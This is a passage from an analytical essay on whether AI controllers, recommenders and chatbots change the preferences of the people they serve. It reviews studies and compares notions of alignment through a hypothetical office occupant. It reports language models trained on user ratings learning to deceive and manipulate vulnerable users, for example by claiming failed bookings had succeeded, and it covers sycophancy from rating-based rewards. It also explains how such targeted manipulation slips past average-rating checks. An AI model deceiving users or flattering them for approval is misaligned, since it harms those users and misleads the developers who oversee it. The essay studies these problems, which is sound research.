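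The best evidence from private homes comes from Ontario. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, analysed 2,133 thermostats in the summer of 2019. The manufacturer, Ecobee, invited 1,319 of these households, chosen at random, to switch on a feature that cools the home before electricity becomes expensive and then lets it warm up. Depending on the household's settings, the thermostat could let the home get 1 to 4 °F (about 0.6 to 2.2 °C) warmer than the programmed temperature. During the six most expensive hours of the day, the feature cut the air conditioner's running time by about 44 minutes, or 88%. Discomfort, measured as the difference between the actual and preferred temperature, rose by an average of 0.20 to 0.25 degrees in those hours, nearly all of it in homes where people were usually in during the day.

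People seldom overrode the feature, and Blonz and colleagues found no later change in the settings that control it. They conclude that households will accept slight discomfort to save money, which is reasonable for people who enrolled voluntarily and already paid time-of-day prices. The gap between actual and preferred temperature rose quickly just before people intervened, so overrides carry some information about discomfort. But the researchers treat the household's programmed schedule as its preferred temperature, so their measure of discomfort cannot show whether living with warmer afternoons changed what people liked.

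*Nudging and usage of thermal comfort-related systems* reports a smaller experiment in which messages persuaded people in a warm room to use their desk fans less and put up with the discomfort, while some of them wanted more strongly than before to be cooler. A controller that measured discomfort by fan use would have recorded less discomfort.

### Nobody has measured drift

None of these building studies set out to measure whether a learning controller changed its occupants' preferences. Some controller designs allow for changing preferences. *Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings* used about 19 months of complaints from a large open-plan office and compared versions of its algorithm that did and did not let preferences vary over time. Such an algorithm can track a change in preferences without identifying its cause.

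Controllers that learn from models of people are even less likely to reveal drift. Ihianle and colleagues kept each participant's votes in time order, fitted the comfort model to the first 70% and tested it on the last 20%. Some versions of the model included the weather over the previous eight hours, but none included the temperatures a person had lived with over several months. The data set had no indoor temperatures, so the controllers' actions were stand-ins for real heating and cooling, and nobody experienced them. Of the three controllers, the one that looked only one step ahead achieved the highest predicted comfort, but the models of taste were fixed, so the other two could not raise predicted comfort by changing people's preferences.

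An older simulation did let the occupant respond. In *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021) penalized a smart home by one point whenever its occupant changed the temperature or humidity. The occupant, also a learning program, chose between resting, watching television and exercising. With the smart home running, the occupant switched activities more often and took longer to adjust the settings. When two occupants shared a home, some pairs reordered their activities so that they wanted similar conditions at the same time.

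The simulated people changed their behaviour but not their preferences, because Fanger's formula determined their comfort throughout. Suman and colleagues compared homes with and without the smart system, which shows an effect on the simulated person but not what caused it. The extra time spent on the settings probably lowered the smart home's score, so it looks more like a side effect than a strategy.

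Ecobee could measure drift in the Ontario experiment by switching the feature off for everyone the next summer and comparing the schedules that the two groups of households programmed for themselves. If the invited group chose warmer afternoons, the previous summer's warmer afternoons might have changed their preferences, but they might also have learned how much money they could save. A short questionnaire about comfort at fixed temperatures would help distinguish these explanations.

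### Recommenders

Early work on whether recommenders change people's tastes relied mostly on simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Recommenders trained to maximize long-term engagement steered these users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. This showed that an incentive to shift preferences exists in such a setting, and that ordinary training can produce recommenders that act on it. The size of the shift depended on the rule the researchers had written for how users change.

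*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved some opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

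Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. This resembles the Chinese migrants, who adapted faster in one direction than in the other, but there is a simpler explanation. People followed more conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards, so those activists' posts appeared in the chronological feed too. The algorithm had changed what people would see later, in addition to any changes it made in the people themselves.

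This is good evidence that a feed can change attitudes, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm changed them because doing so increased engagement. Conservative posts may have attracted more clicks given users' existing opinions, with the shift in opinion as a by-product. Distinguishing these explanations would have required a second algorithm that could not benefit from users' changed opinions.

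Other experiments changed the feed directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Some people saw more posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw fewer. Feelings toward the other party cooled by about 2 points on a 100-point scale among those who saw more of these posts and warmed by about the same amount among those who saw fewer. The researchers chose the ranking themselves, so the result shows how sensitive people are to a feed, not what a recommender would learn to do.

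In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube. They slanted the recommendations towards one political side but found no consistent effect on attitudes to policy. They warn that academic experiments cannot reliably detect small effects. The manipulation was stronger than in the seven-week feed study, but one session of videos is much less exposure than seven weeks of a feed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

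*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for about 800 users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose, and reported that these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. Ranking by engagement therefore favours angry posts even when readers would rather see something else. These results do not show whether reading such posts changes anyone for longer than a few minutes.

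Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that feeds trained on engagement learn to provoke fast, emotional reactions, and that feedback between users and algorithms turns these into polarization and poor mental health. Evidence like Milli and colleagues' supports the claim about the incentive to provoke such reactions, but testing the claim about its effects requires experiments on people. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health, but treats the incentive as a reason to think that it does. The ten-day X experiment supports part of the claim about political hostility, although the effect is small. The seven-week experiment, which tested a real algorithm, found no significant change in hostility.

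A system can also strongly affect what people choose without having a reward to maximize. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people rated songs by unknown artists, and the site listed the songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. The popular songs differed widely between identical copies of the site, and a song's popularity depended little on its quality.

MusicLab measured choices and the newer experiments measured political attitudes, so neither settles whether recommenders change tastes. Click logs can't settle it either because, as Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, someone who keeps choosing the same kind of post may always have liked it, may have come to like it through earlier exposure, or both. Bowles's requirement that a preference also explain behaviour elsewhere suggests a better test.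 Researchers could assign people to different music recommenders for several months and then see what they choose on a service that has no record of them.

### Language models trained on ratings

With language models, researchers have come closer to observing a system respond to the incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. The tasks included therapy-like conversations, advice about harmful habits and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users where that earned better ratings. In the booking task, for example, a model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users rated the conversation before finding out.

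Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Training can produce this behavior because it rewards even small improvements in the average rating. Suppose that honest answers get an average rating of 6 from everybody, while manipulation gets 10 from the vulnerable 2% and 1 from the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the average to about 1.2, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it to 6.08. A developer who looked only at the average rating would hardly notice that increase, and a random sample of 50 conversations would include, on average, only one with a vulnerable user.

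The models started without the behaviour and learned it from the reward, which is strong evidence about incentives. The evidence about effects on people is weak. The researchers decided which simulated users were vulnerable and how they would respond, so the experiment can't show how many real people are like them. The models also needed only a good rating at the end of the conversation, which didn't require changing anyone's lasting preferences.

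An OpenAI update in April 2025 suggests that real users' ratings can push a model in a similar direction. The update, released on 25 April, made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

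OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The users' approval counted in favour of the release, even though the update had trained the model partly to obtain approval. A measure that didn't depend on users' approval would have been more useful than more ratings.

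The episode is evidence about a real product and real ratings, but OpenAI's explanation is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result, because the company had changed several things at once and did not publish a version of the update without the new reward. OpenAI described what happened to the model and worried that it was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, but did not report whether users became angrier or more impulsive.

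An experiment at Meta isolated the reward more clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict which answers would receive a "love" reaction from users, then used its predictions as one of several rewards for a chatbot. In a randomized test on real users, the new chatbot received 28% more of these reactions. Because models could exploit this reward, the researchers had to balance it carefully against other goals. The number of reactions cannot show whether the chatbot had become more useful or more ingratiating, or had made people more inclined to react.

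*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which about 1,600 participants read or received advice about conflicts with others from a model that was either sycophantic or not. After sycophantic advice, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that advice as better and were more willing to use the model again.

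Together with the training studies, this suggests that ratings can reward behaviour that changes people, though they may not reward the change itself. People may have given high ratings simply because agreement is pleasant, with their greater certainty a side effect. Researchers could test whether the change itself raises ratings by having people rate new answers some days later. If those who had received sycophantic advice gave higher ratings than other people to an answer that agreed with them, the earlier advice would have made them easier to please.

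### How far a chatbot can move people

If language models did learn to influence users over months, the effect might still be small. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against a user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

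This is a useful check on claims that everyday chatbots could quietly change people's minds. People did change their views on the policy after the openly persuasive conversation, so the weak covert effect probably has more to do with the method than with fixed views. An assistant can slip in an argument only when the subject comes up, and most people seldom ask about economic policy. Still, if one company's assistant moved a whole electorate by a point, it would matter in a close election.

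The experiment tested whether the chatbot could influence people, not whether it had an incentive to. The researchers decided what it should argue, and it gained nothing from success. The direction of the influence also differed from what thumbs-up ratings reward, since a model trained on them would be more likely to agree with people than to argue against them. Agreement could strengthen views people already hold. Cheng and colleagues found such an effect after brief exposure, but nobody knows how large it would be after eight weeks.

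Other studies of persuasion have the same limits. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a language model that had been given a harmful hidden objective. The model's ability to shift beliefs is relevant to what a badly designed product could do. But the researchers chose that objective, whereas the models studied by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate users without being told to.

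Tomašev and colleagues cite several persuasion experiments to support the assumption that personal assistants influence their users. In one, by Costello and others, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. That AI argued for a particular conclusion, whereas the assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' model pulls users back towards their past values. The researchers choose a number for the strength of that pull, and experiments on persuading people of a new view give little guidance on what it should be.

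A company that already tests its chatbots on random groups of users could measure the incentive and the effect together by training two otherwise identical models, one with a reward from user ratings and one without, and giving each to a random group for eight weeks. It would then survey both groups about their opinions and their reliance on the chatbot, and the survey would play no part in training. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the company would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1 point. If it also surveyed people beforehand, and their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 3,500 in each group would be enough.

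## Which of a person's preferences to serve

Even if researchers could measure exactly how much a system changes people's preferences, its designers would still have to decide which preferences it should serve. Suppose Daniel, who keeps his home at 18 °C, takes a job in an office kept at 23 °C, and after a year he wants 23 °C there. Suppose also that the tests described earlier have ruled out thinner clothes and resignation as explanations, so his preference itself has changed. The designers have to decide what temperature the controller should have given him when he arrived and what it should give him now.

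Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making such decisions, which they call notions of alignment. Under most of them, a system chooses the plan with the highest total score, and they differ in which version of the person does the scoring.

The habit model turns nearly all of these notions into a temperature. Suppose Daniel's habit level moves halfway towards the office temperature every quarter, if we ignore his hours at home. With the office at 23 °C, it rises from 18 °C to 20.5 °C after one quarter and to 22.7 °C after four. Some of the notions also depend on the inaction policy. Here, that is the landlord's old thermostat, which would keep the office at 23 °C. Daniel has the office to himself, and we assume for now that heating costs nothing.

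| Notion of alignment | Who scores each quarter | Plan for his first year | Plan after a year at 23 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Daniel as he is in that quarter | 18 °C | About 23 °C |
| Final reward | Daniel as he is at the end of the plan | 18 °C, but 23 °C is almost as good | About 23 °C, but 18 °C is almost as good |
| Initial reward | Daniel as he was on arrival, when the developers learned his preferences | 18 °C | 18 °C |
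| Natural shifts reward | Daniel as he would have been in that quarter without the controller | 18, 20.5, 21.8 and 22.4 °C | About 23 °C |
| Constrained real-time reward | Daniel as he is in that quarter, but his preferences must develop as they would have without the controller | 23 °C | 23 °C |
| Myopic reward | Daniel as he is now, with no planning beyond the current quarter | 18 °C | About 23 °C |
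| Privileged reward | The version of Daniel that the designers consider correct | Whatever that version likes | Whatever that version likes |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become, none of whom may find the plan worse than inaction | 23 °C | 23 °C |

The choice of notion matters mainly in the first year. Once Daniel has adapted, 23 °C is the right temperature under most of the notions, even if a different one was right when he arrived.

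### When his own reactions decide

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the right judge of it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) similarly argues that a chatbot respects people's freedom to define their own preferences when it learns each user's preferences and keeps updating what it has learned. Gârbacea reports that personalized models do 15 to 30% better on the LaMP benchmark, and argues that fixed safety limits can keep the risks of lock-in and manipulation manageable. But a better fit to users' preferences doesn't show whether the model helped shape them.

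Optimizing real-time reward keeps Daniel comfortable for two years if heating is free. At the heating price used in Ruth's case, a controller that planned four quarters ahead would start the second year with the temperature 1.25 °C below his habit level, and 0.75 °C of that reduction would serve only to make him cheaper to satisfy later.

Myopic reward removes the 0.75 °C but keeps the other half degree, so his habit level still drifts down. It also rules out useful planning and leaves an incentive for any influence that works within the quarter, such as a flattering display panel.

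Final reward rests on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, once their preferences are more refined. In Daniel's case, it can leave out almost all the discomfort of a sudden change. If heating costs 1 unit for every degree above 18 °C, a controller with this target would turn the heating off at the start of the second year. Daniel would feel about 29 units of discomfort during that year. By the end he would be used to 18.3 °C, and judged by that preference, the whole year would contain only 0.3 units. The habit model overstates how completely people adapt to cold, but even partial adaptation would leave some of his discomfort out of the total.

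Carroll and colleagues say final reward resembles the standard training of chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. A model can win these comparisons by flattering the judges, sounding authoritative or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues also list this training method under myopic reward, so it isn't always obvious which notion a real system follows.

### When an earlier or imagined self decides

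With initial reward, Daniel's later preferences don't affect the score, so the controller has no direct reason to change them, but it also ignores them. After his year at 23 °C, it would take the office back to 18 °C. He would be very uncomfortable for a quarter or two and then get used to it, which would make the plan look right in hindsight.

The result also depends on when the developers collected his votes. If they collected them after the year instead of on arrival, the same rule would keep the office at 23 °C permanently, even if he later moved to a colder flat and wanted 20 °C. Carroll and colleagues give a more serious example of this lock-in. A therapy chatbot learns the preferences of Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

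Initial reward can even create a reason to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to start writing, but living as a poet makes him hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant should keep him writing however miserable he becomes.

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the standard change as the person would have changed anyway. If the person could have changed in more than one way, it weights each possible version of them by its probability under inaction. For Daniel, the controller would raise the temperature from 18 °C to 22.4 °C over the first year to suit an imaginary Daniel who had been sitting at 23 °C all along. The real Daniel would be less adapted to warmth, so he would be too warm in three of the four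 quarters and would experience 16 units of discomfort that a steady 18 °C would have avoided.

The rule's result also depends heavily on the baseline. If Daniel would have worked from home without this office, the rule prescribes 18 °C throughout. Carroll and colleagues object that, with either baseline, the rule rules out helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, and people often see a therapist or take a course to get that help.

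Privileged reward lets designers choose which version of a person to trust, such as the Daniel who has tried both temperatures and knows what each costs. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, belongs to the same family. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with privileged reward if the designers choose well, but doubt that anyone can in complex settings. Even having Daniel try both temperatures would not show which Daniel to trust. On the habit model, if he spent half a year at each, he would prefer whichever came second.

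### When nothing may change him

Constrained real-time reward lets the controller make Daniel as comfortable as it can, provided that his preferences develop exactly as they would have under the old thermostat. In the habit model, any temperature other than the old thermostat's 23 °C would change his preferences differently, so the controller has to leave the old setting unchanged until the last quarter. It can choose freely then because that quarter's effect on him comes after the plan ends. Inaction was also the only permitted policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples.

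ParetoUD, which they also propose, allows influence as long as it is unambiguously desirable. A plan qualifies if

*EU*θ(plan) ≥ *EU*θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

where *EU*θ is the plan's expected total score according to version θ of the person. From the plans that qualify, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying plan is better for one version without being worse for another.

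The controller could get Daniel used to temperatures above or below 23 °C. Any change from 23 °C would be worse under at least one of the preferences he could acquire, so the rule allows only leaving the temperature alone. The rule would also forbid repairing a thermostat stuck at 28 °C, because if Daniel had got used to 28 °C, he would be worse off after the repair. It therefore favors keeping the starting point even when the starting point is bad.

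The test does allow improvements that don't depend on which temperature the occupant likes, such as a quieter fan. Some temperature changes might also nearly pass. In the Chinese survey, people who had moved in either direction rated heated homes as more comfortable than unheated ones. Heating a flat that was at 10 °C would probably please its occupant under nearly any preferences he might come to have.

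### Manipulation or inaction

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too risk-averse. Daniel's case shows why it is hard to avoid both problems. If the controller is scored by the preferences Daniel has after it changes them, it can gain by making him easy to please. Fixing the standard in advance removes that gain, but then the controller can override what he later wants. If every action must be acceptable under every set of preferences he could come to have, the controller can do almost nothing.

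The paper uses small examples to show that each notion can fail. They don't establish how often this would happen with real people, or that no better notion exists. The analysis also assumes that the system already knows a person's possible preferences and how they change. Real systems would have to learn both, so in that respect their problem is harder than the one the paper analyzes.

Another option, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to choose by a weighted combination of a person's past, present and anticipated future values. Tomašev and colleagues cite this proposal as part of the case against freezing preferences. If the Daniel who liked 18 °C and the Daniel who likes 23 °C get equal weight, the best temperature is 20.5 °C, which takes both into account but suits neither. Somebody would also have to choose the weights, and any weight on future selves gives the system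 a reason to influence who those selves will be.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how best to do it. They suggest that AI assistants might also make acceptable compromises, even if nobody can define optimal ones.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story behind them. Daniel's year at 23 °C might have been a relief from a cold, damp flat, or it might have left him needing warmth he can't afford at home. His votes could be the same in both cases, so judging the change requires some standard other than which temperature he likes.

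### What he would like to want

Daniel may want 23 °C but wish he didn't, because his flat at 18 °C now feels cold. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such wishes second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. Brown (2026) uses them as one standard of authenticity in *Recommended Selves*. In Brown's example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but on reflection she does not endorse that desire and would rather be a painter.

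Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about those desires. In a simplified ranking formula that Brown reproduces, the predicted chance that a user will share a post has a weight of 10, that they will comment on it 3, and that they will "like" it 1. None of these indicates whether the user is glad to be someone who shares such posts. Similarly, an override shows that Daniel wants more heat now, but not whether he would like to need less of it.

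If he said he wanted to be comfortable at 18 °C again, the controller could lower the temperature in small steps with his agreement. The strongest argument for this target is that it can distinguish influence a person wants from influence they don't. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot express such a wish directly in their framework, because its reward functions score what the system does and not the change from one reward function to another.

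A second-order desire shouldn't always take priority, however. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided after some thought that her original rule was too strict. The assistant would need to know why she changed her mind, and it can't tell from the second request alone.

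Systems can also influence second-order desires. Brown accepts that people construct some of them in conversation. The lawyer might begin to want another life only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in that job. A controller that earned reward for satisfying Daniel's wishes about his own tastes could therefore shape those wishes by asking him leading questions about energy and the climate.

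Such messages may not make the lower temperature more pleasant. In Rissetto and Schweiker's experiment, the video that appealed to personal norms seems to have reduced comfort among people who expected to dislike the warm room. Daniel could sincerely wish to like 18 °C and still be cold there, so a controller with this target would also need to check whether he was comfortable.

### Health and performance

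Designers could aim for outcomes such as Daniel's health or the quality of his work instead of using his votes. The main reason to do so is that a temperature can still be harmful after he gets used to it. If a cold room were slowly damaging his health, final reward would count his eventual contentment in the room's favour, but a health target would not. The system also could not raise its score on a health target merely by using the display panel to convince him that the room was comfortable.

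Whether a health target favors 18 °C or 23 °C for Daniel depends on the medical evidence. If both are safe for him, a health target gives no reason to prefer either. It works better as a limit on the controller than as its whole objective. The controller could then follow his votes within a safe range but could not get him used to temperatures outside it.

The experiments by Boerstra and Hedge measured symptoms and performance in arithmetic and typing, but they tested the effect of giving people control over the conditions. So they are at best indirect evidence about whether Daniel would work better at 18 °C or 23 °C.

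A controller would have trouble learning from Daniel alone which temperature is better for his work. Suppose his daily output varies with a standard deviation of 10% and the better temperature raises it by 1%. The controller would need nearly 1,600 working days at each temperature for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and he would be adapting the whole time. Experiments with many people could detect such an effect sooner, but they would produce an average that might not apply to Daniel.

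Optimizing for performance also raises the problem of whose interests the controller serves. The employer benefits if the worker is faster, but the worker has to sit in the room. A controller that maximized output could keep him at a temperature he disliked for a 1% gain. This objection applies less to health, because the worker's health is his own, although he may reasonably accept a small risk to it for something he values more.

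### A room he can change

Another approach is to give Daniel real control over the room's temperature instead of looking for the right temperature for him. The designers would then judge the controller by how quickly, how far and how easily he could change it. Real control differs from perceived control, because he could believe he has control when he doesn't.

How much control a thermostat actually gives can vary widely between buildings. At the heating rates Boerstra reported for nine Dutch buildings, warming a room from 18 °C to 23 °C could take between 2 and 25 hours. In one of the slowest buildings, a wall thermostat would give Daniel very little control over the temperature during his working day.

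The best argument for this target is that designers don't have to decide whether Daniel's earlier or later preference is right. He could set the room to 18 °C when he arrived and to 23 °C after his preference changed. Almost every version of him would welcome a working thermostat, so installing one comes closer to passing ParetoUD's test than choosing any particular temperature for him.

Even with a target of this kind, the controller needs a default for when Daniel does nothing, and defaults influence what people choose, as they did in the Delaware dormitories. If Daniel found the office at 23 °C on his first day and left it there, he would get used to 23 °C even though he had full control.

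Control may also preserve the habits people bring with them, as it perhaps did for the newcomers in Southampton. That is good for people who want to stay as they are, but less so for those who would be glad to adapt. The experiments by Boerstra and Hedge suggest that control doesn't reliably make people more comfortable. The stronger reasons to give people control are that most of them want it and that it is useful when their needs change.

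When one person in a shared office controls the room temperature, the others lose control of it. If Daniel works beside somebody who likes 20 °C, designers could give each of them a desk fan or a foot heater, but they would need a rule about whose request counts for the wall thermostat.

### What a good building manager would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role. They reason that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference by itself is an incomplete guide to what matters to someone. Preferences also change and depend on context. In their view, everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on the standards. A system with a limited job would follow standards specific to its task or setting, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

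Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward from people can suit narrow tasks in which those people are willing to trade off one value against another. Heating one office may be such a task, since the main trade-off is between comfort and cost. But Daniel adapts to the temperature however narrow the controller's job is, so their argument about changing preferences still partly applies.

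The office controller's role might be that of a good building manager. Such a manager would tell Daniel on his first day that the office is normally at 23 °C and ask what he would like. After a year, the manager would leave it at 23 °C if he still wanted that, and would not gradually lower it without telling him to get him used to a temperature that costs less. Standards like these can limit how a controller treats Daniel even when nobody knows which of his preferences is right. They can also protect people with few votes, such as a colleague who is ill and needs more warmth.

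Agreed standards can be wrong, however. The 2005 international standard for thermal comfort turned an inaccurate model into a norm. Its top class takes more energy to maintain but improves satisfaction little, if at all.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that occupants should have had more say, but occupants who negotiate a standard have also adapted to the conditions they know. Staff who have spent years at 23 °C may well agree on 23 °C as the proper office temperature, and the standard would then bind later staff with different habits.

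Asking people which temperatures are reasonable in a shared room, rather than which they prefer, could help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize common alignment methods for treating judgements about a particular norm as if they were overall preferences. Daniel might want the office at 23 °C and still agree that anything from 20 °C to 24 °C is reasonable when colleagues share a room. His judgement of what is reasonable is more useful for writing a standard, and his own adaptation may affect it less, although no experiment described here has tested that. Regular reviews would also help to prevent the value lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

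### What OpenAI chose

In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Under this guidance, a model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by the company and subject to human oversight. It should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value, but use judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation.

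Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another of the five values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The remaining values are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and care.

Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should consider how a person might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The document rejects two simpler targets. Optimizing for immediate approval fails people in situations they did not anticipate, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with the model's.

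In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, this rules out a simple form of myopic reward and a privileged reward in which the model chooses the privileged version of the person. The remaining approach is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant than to any of the eight notions. If such a model ran Daniel's office, it would hold 23 °C because he asked for it. It might mention that he was once comfortable at 18 °C and that a cooler office could make his flat feel warmer, but it would not treat a prediction that he would one day be grateful as a reason to lower the temperature.

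This seems a sensible way to treat Daniel's current preferences, but it is less helpful for understanding how he came to have them. His request for 23 °C clearly shows what he wants, but not whether the system caused him to want it. Under the new guidance, models should also use past conversations and memories to understand people's preferences, Newsroom America reports. If a model took part in those conversations, it may have helped form some of the preferences they record.

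Another principle in the Spec is that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions. OpenAI could interpret side effects to include gradual changes in users' tastes, and the model might then have to warn Daniel at the start that a year at 23 °C could make his flat feel cold. Mowshowitz regrets that the revision lets users override this principle. He also notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. A case like Daniel's would be a useful addition, because following his instructions and protecting his ability to choose could lead to different advice on his first day.

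The Spec also differs from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal in who decides the standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes AI that more people can "help shape", and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. But OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries. Users can comment on the standards and adjust many of the defaults, but they don't negotiate the standards.

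Training can also reward behavior that conflicts with a stated target. The Spec says that a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, but according to OpenAI's account of the 2025 GPT-4o update, a reward based on users' ratings may have encouraged the model to do so. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and says it is exploring new training methods to teach them the five values. If users' ratings remain part of the reward, those methods will have to outweigh any reward for pleasing people.

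## Limits on influence, and influence people could accept

Designers who cannot agree on which of a person's preferences a system should serve could still agree to limit how far it changes those preferences. They could penalize the system for the changes it causes, remove its reward for causing them, or cap them. The habit model shows what each method would do in Ruth's office. Her habit level starts at 23 °C and moves halfway towards the room temperature in each period. Heating costs 1 unit per period for every degree above 18 °C. Without a limit, the controller eventually gets her used to 18 °C.

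### Charging for predicted shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers predict how a recommender will change its users before they release it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences from the records and to predict how they change. The developers have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, but not a rule for how preferences develop.
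3. Use the model to simulate the same people's preferences under the new recommender and under a reference treatment that the developers consider safe.
4. Train the new recommender on the simulated people, with an objective that values each chosen item three times.

The objective is:

value under *u*ₜ + ν₁ × value under *u*₀ + ν₂ × value under *u*ₜ(random)

Here *u*ₜ is the person's preferences at step *t* with the new recommender, *u*₀ is their preferences at the start, and *u*ₜ(random) is the preferences they would have at step *t* if a recommender had shown them items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. A recommender that makes people love something they used to dislike scores higher on the first term but is penalized by the other two.

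In the simulation, an ordinary recommender with a long horizon earned 7.49 units of engagement per user, but its items were worth −0.08 when judged by users' starting preferences. The penalized recommender earned 5.28 units, and its items were worth 6.21 by the same measure. Engagement was therefore about 30% lower, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company would probably find hard to accept. They trained the penalized system on the same combined score they used to judge it, so its better score shows that the training worked but leaves open whether the score measures what matters.

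The predictions were least accurate for the ordinary recommender, the system that changed people most. Using the learned model of users, the researchers estimated its combined score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Their estimate for the penalized recommender was nearly right. They still ranked the two correctly, but a developer who relied on the estimates would have thought the ordinary recommender was about twice as good as it was.

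In the office, the simplest version adds a second discomfort term based on what Ruth liked in October, with a weight *w*:

cost = (*T* − *h*)² + *w*(*T* − 23)² + (*T* − 18)

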